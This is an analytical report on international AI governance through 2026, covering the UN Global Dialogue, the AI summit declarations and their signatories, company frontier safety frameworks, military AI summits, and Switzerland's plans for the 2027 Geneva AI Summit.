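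The panel works by consensus, and the most contested findings needed the most evidence. Ressa described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A risk that most but not all of the 40 experts take seriously may therefore get less space than the majority would have given it. Consensus makes the report harder to dismiss as alarmist, but readers can't assume it lists every risk.

The panel also acknowledged that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel did not recommend what they should do in the meantime. Its mandate rules that out, and its co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its work, according to Tanner and colleagues. That fear was reasonable given the American objections.

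Bengio told delegates that policy would be their job. But the Dialogue adopts no texts, so governments can hear a warning from the panel without having to respond to it. The UN's climate panel also avoids prescribing policy, but unlike the AI panel, it reports to governments that negotiate agreements at a conference every year.

On 8 July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. Dignum, a professor at Umeå University, had moderated a discussion at the Dialogue the day before. Ressa had already said at the opening that the panel's members "answered to no government and no organization, only to the evidence".

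A co-chair's assurance cannot settle the matter. The findings on concentrated computing power and weak safeguards are awkward for the leading companies and the two leading AI powers, which is some evidence that neither group dictated them. But they do not show how the panel dealt with outside ties like those Ukraine had objected to. Outsiders could judge better from the members' declarations of interest and a record of who drafted each chapter and how the panel handled dissent.

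### Costa Rica's proposal

The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI took up most of the second morning. One of its two co-chairs, the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, said that the world did not need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented". The transcript, United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, records her proposal for what she called "minimal viable interoperability". Before the second Dialogue in May 2027, countries would make progress on five things:

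- shared terms, so that regulators mean the same thing by the same word;
- comparable risk classes, so that one country can see how another's "high-risk" category relates to its own;
- consistent documentation, so that a hospital or court can assess a system built abroad;
- compatible incident reports, so that a failure in one country can warn others;
- methods for testing systems in many languages.

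Later, countries would recognise one another's tests, audits and certificates. Each would keep its own laws and could introduce the changes as its institutions allowed.

Other speakers gave examples of the problem. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry said that the same model can count as high-risk in one country, be lightly regulated in another and require a government filing in a third. She added that when a system fails in one country, nothing ensures that regulators elsewhere hear of it before the same failure occurs in theirs. The Universal Postal Union pointed out that an automated customs flag or risk score immediately affects everyone further along a parcel's route.

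AI systems also need to be tested in more languages, because a developer that tests only in English would never find errors in the others. Ressa had told the opening session that machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides.

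Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the proposal, on the grounds that its five parts are technical and not overtly political, so countries can work on them even while tensions are high. This is plausible for documentation and language tests. Risk classes are more political, because a government that classes a welfare algorithm as high-risk usually gives its own welfare office new duties. Even shared terms could be hard to agree on. A speaker from the Indian technology company Infosys said that "transparency" in an ISO standard means a model must be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it means a company must provide evidence such as system logs.

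The proposal's main weakness is that Bogantes named nobody to do the work and identified no funding for it. She gave countries ten months, five of which have passed.

### Who should check the evidence

The session's other co-chair, Rebecca Finlay, heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and campaign groups. She asked for a stronger independent evidence base, more disclosure by companies, and public tracking of progress. Few of the governance frameworks the scientific panel examined had been tested to see whether they work, and one panel member said the existing tests come from the companies developing the AI.

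France wanted countries to work together on evaluating models independently before release. A panel member from Australia's national science agency went further and said developers should not be allowed to deploy a system whose risk exceeds a government limit. She also wanted testing to continue after release, because an AI agent may behave differently depending on the tools and data a customer gives it.

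Celeste Saulo, the head of the World Meteorological Organization, offered her own field as an example to follow. Weather services have exchanged data across borders for more than 150 years, and they trust one another's forecasts partly because they can compare them with the weather that follows. The comparison with AI is limited, because a forecast can be checked within days, while an AI model that has passed every test may never have faced the situation in which it would fail.

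### What states asked for

Delegates from Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Australia said that rules can be compatible without being identical. But governments disagreed about who should write the common parts. Pakistan wanted the UN to develop safety norms, with all states taking part as equals, and complained that a few states and companies now set the standards. Australia preferred to build on existing work, such as ISO's standards. Japan recommended the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code for AI developers that began in the G7, and Lithuania recommended the Council of Europe's AI convention.

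Most speakers did not ask for binding global rules. Bangladesh did call for binding legal obligations alongside ethical standards, and Bahrain said it was leading early work towards a study of a possible AI treaty.

Latvia made one of the few specific requests about security. While gathering data for a European language model, its developers had to filter out millions of articles from a disinformation network that was trying to influence AI systems. Latvia asked for common rules on recording where training data comes from and for a way to warn other countries about such attacks.

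Developing countries spoke more about resources than about rules. Indonesia's minister summed up her position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister listed unreliable electricity, poor connections, expensive devices and low digital literacy, and said that his country lacked scale "yet we are expected to meet the same high standards". He said Malawi could either accept unacceptable risks or be left behind. Rwanda's minister focused instead on the difficulty African companies have in growing across borders when every market has its own rules.

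Guterres offered these countries a new network on AI skills, for which more than 20 states had nominated research and training centres, and promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. Pakistan and Zimbabwe backed the fund. Guterres said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison.

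Coordination is lacking as well as money. A UNESCO official told the Dialogue that 66 UN bodies run 623 AI initiatives, but only 87 involve more than one body. A small ministry looking for help may have to deal with a dozen agencies that do not work together. The UN launched an expanded website at the meeting that lists what each agency offers, which makes the help easier to find but does not add to it.

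### The American and European statements

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She talked mainly about adoption, saying that governments should use AI to improve their own services and help the public trust it. She called voluntary cooperation between government and industry the only approach to AI security "agile enough to meet challenges as they arise". In her view, industry understood where AI was heading and government did not. She hoped that exports of American AI would create an opportunity for "bilateral diplomacy". She did not mention the UN or its panel.

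Roberto Viola of the European Commission spoke for the EU. The full text of his statement, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), calls for an independent scientific baseline to prevent a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technical advances at any cost. Viola left that warning out of the shorter version he read aloud. The EU also considered it critical that the panel be able to work free of outside pressure.

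The two statements have more in common than their tone suggests. Both present AI as a source of growth and treat public trust as a condition for adoption. The EU describes its own approach as "AI-first" and did not ask for a global version of its AI Act. The clearest difference is that Strickland wanted governments to rely on the companies' knowledge, while the EU wanted them to rely on peer-reviewed evidence from people independent of the companies.

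They might still agree on sharing information about incidents. The EU's text mentions the need for "timely information-sharing" after recent developments in advanced AI. A month before the Dialogue, the American under secretary of state Jacob Helberg said the United States was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but it had not decided, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Such coordination would overlap with the incident reports in Costa Rica's proposal. But Helberg was talking about partner countries and remained "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies, so the United States would probably want to coordinate outside the UN.

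### Four areas of convergence, and a gap

UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging. In short form:

1. AI holds great promise for development but also has wide-ranging effects, so countries must weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
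3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

These points have limited value because hardly any government would object to them. The second does not specify who should invest or how much. The fourth includes a call to "identify areas of possible convergence", so part of the agreement was to look for common ground.

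Security is almost entirely missing from the four areas of convergence. Each of the Dialogue's four themes has a matching area except safe, secure and trustworthy AI, although the fourth area refers to "interoperable approaches". None of the areas mentions cyberattacks, model theft, independent testing or the control of AI agents.

Delegates had heard plenty about these subjects. Guterres put safety first among his priorities and asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems. Ressa described how an AI model had recently found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and warned that this ability helps attackers as well as defenders. The gap suggests that the co-chairs did not think governments were moving toward agreement on security, not that they ignored what they heard, since the summary also covers the discussions.

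The four areas omit two requests from civil society groups. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions asked the co-chairs to make a precautionary approach the baseline for AI. They also wanted the summary to name uses that states should ban or suspend, such as social scoring, mass biometric surveillance, and AI that significantly helps people make biological or chemical weapons.

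Child protection comes closest to a concrete norm, because Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules. Companies would test any system accessible to children for risks to them, under independent oversight. They would prevent their AI from producing sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove such images. If a child showed signs of distress, the system would stop and connect the child to a person who could help. The co-chairs' third area also aims to protect children but includes none of these details.

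### How observers judged the meeting

Observers judge the Dialogue largely by what they think it is for. Aneja and Gupta, two researchers at India's Digital Futures Lab, wrote on the Global Network Initiative's blog that the harms under discussion were already well documented and that the UN lacked the authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They wanted mandatory disclosure by companies and enforceable red lines. They also regretted the absence of the United States. The United States was not entirely absent, since Strickland spoke, but it kept its participation at a low level.

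Their complaint about enforcement is accurate, but it is hard to see how the Dialogue could have addressed it. A body with power over companies would need a new mandate and the cooperation of the United States, which opposes even the current mandate. Chatham House concedes that the Dialogue cannot constrain the United States or China, and thinks it would be most useful in helping other countries make their rules compatible. This goal is more modest, but 163 delegations could act on it.

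The Brookings briefing reports the views of unnamed experts at a forum later in July. Several took a positive view of the Dialogue, and more than one called it the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The attendance figures support the positive view. If the co-chairs counted only UN members, at most 30 were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 countries outside all seven prominent AI initiatives sent a delegation.

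Attending did not guarantee influence, however. On the second afternoon, the chair closed the list of government speakers before everyone had spoken. The five civil society coalitions complained that they had few chances to talk directly with governments and had trouble getting visas. At the session on safe AI, a speaker for an Indian research centre stood in for a colleague who had not received a visa in time.

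In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, asked for commitments with financing and measurable progress. The four areas of convergence fall short of that standard because they include no funding amount or target.

### New York and after

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, possibly on the 3rd and 4th. In his closing speech, Tammsaar relayed a challenge to arrive there with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" instead of restated principles.

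What happens after that is unclear. Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes an annual meeting, while Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution sets dates and places for only two sessions, which may explain the difference. Governments could settle the question when they review the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Guterres, who has championed the Dialogue, leaves office at the end of December 2026. His successor cannot abolish it, because the General Assembly created it, but Chatham House warns that the UN could make it a lower priority.

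### The four tests

The procedural test does not apply to the co-chairs' summary because governments never adopted it and had no chance to object to it. The summary therefore cannot count as a consensus text, however uncontroversial its contents are.

Attendance was far above the minimum of about 65 states, and both critical states, the United States and China, spoke, China through its ambassador in Geneva. But attending does not commit a government to the chairs' conclusions, least of all the United States. Latvia and Ethiopia asked for parts of Costa Rica's proposal, and Zimbabwe asked for countries to recognise one another's AI ethics standards, but nobody has counted how many states would support the whole proposal.

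None of the four areas of convergence is precise enough for an outsider to recognise a breach. Costa Rica's proposal is more precise, since anyone will be able to check in May 2027 whether countries have a common format for incident reports, but not who is at fault if they don't. The rules in Guterres's child safety pledge are the most precise, because they specify what a company must do, but they are only a proposal.

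As of December 2026, the Dialogue has not yet changed practice. The panel is working on its next report, and centres in more than 20 countries have begun to cooperate on training. Germany told the Dialogue that it would set up a national AI safety and security institute, but its minister brought that plan to the meeting, so it was not a result of the Dialogue.

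## Declarations signed at the AI summits

A separate series of AI summits, each hosted by a different country, has produced a declaration at every meeting so far, whereas the Geneva Dialogue gave governments no text to accept or reject. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The summits have no consensus rule. Governments that support a declaration sign it and the others don't, so a single state cannot block a text the way Russia did at the weapons conference.

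### Four summits and their texts

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) was the first agreement. In it, 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and said the developers of these models have a special responsibility for safety. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

Governments signed two texts at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement with examples of severe risks, such as a model that helps terrorists make biological weapons or one that evades human oversight. The ministers planned to work out when such risks become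 severe and to have proposals ready before the next summit. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis moved to access, jobs and energy. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives a later count of 61 countries. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists more than 70 names, but these include UN bodies, research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face.

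The figures for New Delhi also vary, because governments kept joining after the summit. India counted 88 signatories on 21 February 2026 and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund.

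The table counts only countries.

| Summit | Countries | US | China | UK | Most demanding sentence on safety or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 (29 with New Zealand) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developers of the most advanced AI "have a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 | Yes | No | Yes | Governments plan to identify thresholds for severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit |
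| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | No | "We will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "we recognize the importance of security in AI systems" |

Choosing the most demanding sentence in each declaration takes some judgement. Word counts are a cruder measure but show the same trend. The word "risk" appears more than 15 times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi one, which does not contain the word "safety" either.

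### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

The British government said it agreed with much of the Paris statement, but that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, including on cybersecurity.

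The American reasons are less well documented. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* treats the objection to diversity language as widespread speculation. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance said he was "not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked Europe's "excessive regulation". The objection to multilateralism is consistent with later US policy. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to set up the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, and the US government has since opposed both.

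The British and American governments therefore had nearly opposite complaints. If France had added more on global governance to satisfy Britain, it would have given the United States another reason not to sign.

Britain's explanation looks weaker in hindsight, because a year later it signed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less about global governance and national security. At the time, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Britain may not have wanted to sign without the United States, since the two made the same choice at all four summits. The official explanation does not confirm this, and British ministers may instead have come to expect less of summit texts by 2026.

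### Rejecting global governance and signing anyway

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, told the summit on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP reported the speech while delegates were still waiting for the declaration, and his remarks seemed to suggest that the United States would stay out again, as it had in Paris. Kratsios complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". He also said that AI governance "must be local", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026).

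Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration came out late on Saturday with American and Chinese support. The Indian government's final list confirms both signatures.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February that the EU circulated to its member states, differs from the final version only in spelling and grammar. The wording was already this soft ten days before Kratsios spoke, so India did not weaken it overnight to win over the Americans, though American negotiators may have influenced earlier drafts.

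The speech and the signature are compatible because the declaration contains nothing that Kratsios would call global governance. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. Governments mostly "recognize" or "take note of" things, such as a shared collection of tools for testing AI, and they promise to respect national sovereignty. The declaration does not mention the UN's panel or Dialogue, or gender equality, all of which the Paris statement included.

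A government that signs such a text has found nothing in it worth refusing, but might still reject a rule. Russia and Ukraine both signed, as did Iran and Israel, and none of them had to change anything. The United States probably also had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with its host, since Kratsios used the summit to promote a programme for exporting American AI, with new public finance to help other countries buy it.

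Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* still considers the American signature noteworthy, after the United States refused to sign in Paris. The signature at least spares Switzerland, the 2027 host, from having to bring the United States back into the summits. But if Switzerland wants a more demanding text, it cannot assume that the 90 countries will sign again.

### What became of the Seoul promises

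The ministers in Seoul hoped to have proposals on severe risks ready before the Paris summit. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains a threshold for such risks. The Paris signatories only praised the earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there".

The ministers at Seoul had looked forward to a final international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI before the Paris summit, and a group led by Yoshua Bengio published it in time, in January 2025.

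The most specific promises in Seoul came from companies. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they undertook to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, according to the text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. A safety framework is a company's plan for detecting and handling severe risks from its models. Sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is an organisation that tests AI models. Its separate list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows what the twenty had done by early 2025:

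| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published nothing (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

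Companies wrote at most nine of the twelve frameworks because of the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, which served as models for the Seoul text, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation. Some of the other nine might have appeared anyway, but so many companies probably would not have written similar documents within months of each other without a common deadline.

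Safety policies from the other eight signatories were still missing in November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight include all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu). No government had a way to penalise any of the eight.

In Seoul, each company also promised to define the level of risk it considered intolerable and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. Taken literally, this is stricter than anything in the four government declarations. But each company sets its own limit and decides whether its model has reached it.

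Reviewers have found this promise hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave the twelve frameworks low scores on 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and oversee risks. The paper suggested that low scores might be natural in such a young field, but it also found commitments so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found it often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks at all. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

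A company can publish a framework and still get poor marks for safety. In a July 2026 assessment of nine companies, the best grade was Anthropic's C+, according to *세계 AI 기업 안전 성적표…9개 기업 중 'C+'가 최고점* (이, 2026). Three companies failed: xAI, which had published a framework; Mistral, which had promised one; and DeepSeek, which had never signed the commitments.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It is also voluntary, but it extends safety checks to outside audits and supervision by company boards, according to 유 (2026), in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대*. Audits would fill the gap that reviewers found in the Seoul commitments, if the auditors are independent and publish enough of their findings. All six companies had also joined the Seoul commitments, though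 Nvidia joined only after the summit. This time they signed at the seat of one government, which fits Kratsios's view that governance must be local but leaves other countries to rely on an arrangement they had no part in.

### The summits on military AI

The Paris statement covered only civilian uses of AI. Military uses are the subject of separate summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. These summits cover the autonomous weapons discussed in Geneva as well as other military uses, such as AI that helps commanders make decisions.

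RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares the three meetings so far:

| Summit | States endorsing the text | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 40 by 26 February | No | No |

In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states attending signed the declaration on the day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. The report describes this as around a third, but it is 41 per cent. Five more states joined over the next three weeks, raising the share to 47 per cent.

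Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, blamed a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits on military AI but fear being at a disadvantage if their adversaries ignore them. Neither explanation has much to do with the text's wording. The signatories accepted 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons.

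The drafters also left out the hardest demand put to them, a binding agreement to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control. An expert commission set up through the REAIM process had recommended it. RSIS was not surprised by this, since every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons in 2025. The summit ended with no sign of whether there will be a fourth.

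Two weeks after the A Coruña summit, the United States and China both signed the declaration in New Delhi. They were evidently still willing to sign an international text on AI, provided it contained no commitments for their armed forces.

### Do vaguer texts attract more signatures?

Among the four declarations on civilian AI, the less precise texts seem to have more signatories. A reasonable order from most to least precise is Seoul (27 signatories), Bletchley (28), Paris (58) and New Delhi (90).

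The match is perfect, but it rests on only four texts, which would line up this way by chance once in 24 times if precision had no effect. The Seoul and Bletchley texts are also only one signatory country apart, and ranking Bletchley as the more precise of the two would make the match imperfect.

The bigger problem with comparing signature counts is that the later summits were much larger. Britain invited a small group to Bletchley, and all 28 countries represented there supported the declaration, so even a vaguer text could not have collected 90 signatures. Paris drew participants from more than 100 countries.

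Of the 28 countries that supported the Bletchley Declaration, 25 signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, 22 are on the Canadian list for Paris, and 26 signed in New Delhi. Support within this group fell between Seoul and Paris, although the Paris text was vaguer. The six missing from the Paris list were Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States. Most of the growth in signatures came from countries that had not been at Bletchley, which made up 64 of the 90 signatories in New Delhi.

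Domestic politics also affects whether a government signs. The United States signed the fairly specific Seoul text under President Biden but refused to sign the vague Paris text nine months later under President Trump. A government can object to a text's subject even when the text imposes no obligations.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from a second text at the Paris summit, which called for restrictions on fully autonomous military systems. Only 26 of 60 countries agreed to it, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, while about 60 signed the general statement. The host and date cannot explain the gap because they were the same for both texts. The difference in subject might explain it, because governments are more cautious about military AI than civilian AI, whatever the wording.

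The REAIM series is evidence against this, since support fell from more than 60 states to 40 even though the drafters had avoided the most demanding proposals. Together, the summits modestly support the weaker claim that removing obligations makes it possible to get nearly everyone to sign, as in New Delhi, but that a text without obligations can still fail if important governments object to its subject or its politics.

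### The four tests

The procedural test is hard to apply to summits, because a government that dislikes a text can decline to sign it without objecting. Bletchley comes closest to passing, since every country represented there supported the declaration. China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not join the statement, and the United States and Britain openly refused to sign in Paris. India published only the names of those that agreed, so its list does not show who had objections.

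The New Delhi declaration is the only summit text to have the minimum support of about 65 states, including both critical states. The Bletchley Declaration had the support of both, but of only 28 countries in total. The Paris statement fell slightly short of the minimum and lacked the United States. The military texts lost the support of one critical state in Seoul and of the other in A Coruña.

None of the four government declarations is precise enough for an outsider to recognise a breach. The ministers in Seoul came closest because they set a date, but they described their proposals as an ambition. The companies' promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit was precise enough, and METR was able to list which companies had kept it. An outsider can't judge whether the companies have kept their promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous, because each company defines "too dangerous"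 for itself.

That one precise promise has also had the clearest practical effect. Up to nine companies published frameworks after making it, and lawmakers have begun to build on such frameworks. In September 2025, for example, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish one. As of December 2026, the promise to hold back dangerous models is not yet established in practice. The audits agreed at the White House may produce better evidence on this, at least for the six companies that signed.

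## Switzerland as a neutral host: the Montreux Document and the 2027 Geneva AI Summit

Switzerland, the host of the 2027 Geneva AI Summit, has convened governments on a sensitive security subject before. Those talks produced the Montreux Document of 2008, a non-binding text on private military and security companies, which guard convoys and embassies, train soldiers and sometimes fight.

### How the Montreux Document came about

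In Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States and its allies relied on tens of thousands of contractors, and many people believed that the companies employing them operated in a legal vacuum. Switzerland and the ICRC took up the problem in early 2006. It became more urgent in September 2007, when guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad.

The organisers began with a small group. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies (PMSCs)* lists the 17 states that finished the text. These states had a particular interest in the companies or in humanitarian law. The United States hired many of the companies, several of the largest were British, and the companies worked in Iraq and Afghanistan. China also took part, and company representatives and campaign groups contributed.

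The group avoided making new law. The first part of the document restates what international law already requires of the state that hires a company, the state where the company operates, and the state where it is based. A government could accept this part without taking on any new duty. One of its main points is that a state remains responsible for tasks it contracts out.

The second part lists about 70 good practices, such as licensing companies, training their staff and punishing misconduct. Some go further than the law. For example, governments should not let contractors take part in combat, according to a 2008 summary of the document in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Governments acknowledge duty to control private military and security companies*. International law does not forbid letting them do so, according to a Swissinfo article on the views of DCAF, a Geneva centre that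 advises governments on security forces. Because the document presents its recommendations as good practice, states could accept them without conceding that they were law.

Experts drafted the Montreux Document, and lawyers from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) worked on its substance with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC's standing in humanitarian law made it harder to dismiss the text as one government's opinion. The states met four times and adopted the document by consensus in September 2008, according to the FDFA's *The Montreux Document*.

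Other states could join later by sending a letter to the Swiss authorities, and DCAF offers a one-paragraph model. The document now has the support of 61 states, the EU, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. According to FDFA's *Participating States of the Montreux Document*, Japan became the fiftieth state in February 2014, so only eleven more have joined in the almost thirteen years since.

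### Did it change what companies and states do?

The document led to a code of conduct for the companies themselves in November 2010. About 700 companies had signed it by 2013, when signing involved no checks. That year governments, companies and civil society groups set up an association in Geneva to certify and monitor members and handle complaints. In the FDFA's *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*, an interview for the document's fifteenth anniversary, a Swiss official said 126 companies had adopted the code. Some of the others had probably merged or closed, but many seem to have been unwilling to be inspected.

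Customers gave companies a reason to accept inspection. The US State Department, for example, required membership of the association for its main contract for guarding diplomats.

There is less evidence on conduct. In the same interview, the official said that 46 of the 59 states then taking part had a specific law on these companies. He also cited an unnamed study that found that putting the document into national law makes compliance more likely and helps reduce violence against civilians. But governments that pass such laws may already have supervised their contractors more closely than others did.

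*Montreux Five Years On*, a critical review summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shadow Report Launch*, described significant and continuing problems in how states were carrying out the Montreux Document. DCAF still considers weak national regulation the main problem.

A text like the Montreux Document works slowly, as Switzerland's own experience shows. In 2010 Aegis, a large British security company with American contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan, set up an office in Switzerland, which had no federal law on such companies. Switzerland passed one only after the public controversy that followed, and the law draws heavily on the document's good practices. It came into force in 2015, and the authorities have since examined more than 2,500 planned services under it.

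Russia never joined the Montreux Document, and its Wagner Group fought in Ukraine and in several African countries. Swiss officials argue that Wagner makes the document more relevant, because public attention creates a chance to improve regulation. That may be true of companies that guard embassies, but the document had no visible effect on Russia's use of Wagner as an army. A UN working group is now discussing a new international instrument, but new rules remain difficult to agree on, even with the Montreux Document as a starting point. At the group's April 2026 session, according to DCAF, states worried that some proposals would conflict with their national laws or existing obligations.

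### The plan for June 2027

The AI summit will take place at Palexpo on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the official page of the Swiss communications office, lists the summit's priorities as using AI for "prosperity and progress for all" and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe.

In August 2026 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. Gianotti, a physicist, ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She coordinates the preparations, recruits senior participants and encourages initiatives that could become summit results. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026) estimates the cost of the main event at about six million francs.

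That is cheap for an AI summit. Internal papers from 2025 put Britain's costs at about 43 million francs and France's at about 11 million. The government released them under freedom of information rules as *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), by UVEK (the ministry in charge of the summit) and EDA (the foreign ministry). The ministries proposed inviting ministers instead of heads of government because security and protocol for leaders would cost millions more, though they conceded that a leaders' summit would attract more attention. The official announcements of August 2026 name no participants.

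A draft budget from December 2025 allocated 85,000 francs for meetings of about five working groups before the summit and 375,000 for lunches and coffee breaks during it. The two figures are not fully comparable, since the ministries pay their own staff separately. But governments would have to negotiate any detailed text in the working groups, and the draft funded only one in-person meeting for each group.

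Preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" began in September. One in Bern was partly about AI skills, and one in Lausanne covered digital sovereignty, security and AI governance, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

### What the summit should produce

The Federal Council wants "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the summit. Its August announcement does not mention a declaration, although an earlier brochure for sponsors said the working groups would achieve concrete progress, such as declarations or agreements. Swiss officials also want to give the summit series more continuity, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*.

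In spring 2026 the government's advisers heard a similar request for practical results. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a roundtable with 42 participants and 55 written submissions. The most common proposals were:

- toolkits and templates that help companies and public bodies document, audit and review AI systems;
- open multilingual AI models, building on Apertus, a model from Swiss public research institutions;
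- "sandboxes", in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision;
- courses in AI skills for officials, small companies and the public;
- a body or procedure that follows up the results after the summit.

Some respondents also proposed a common format for reporting AI incidents. The summary advised against starting a universal treaty process. Most of the people consulted came from Swiss institutions and companies or the Swiss offices of firms such as Nvidia and Amazon, so the proposals are weak evidence of what other governments would accept. One submission urged Switzerland to engage China actively, on the grounds that a neutral host is credible only if it reaches both sides.

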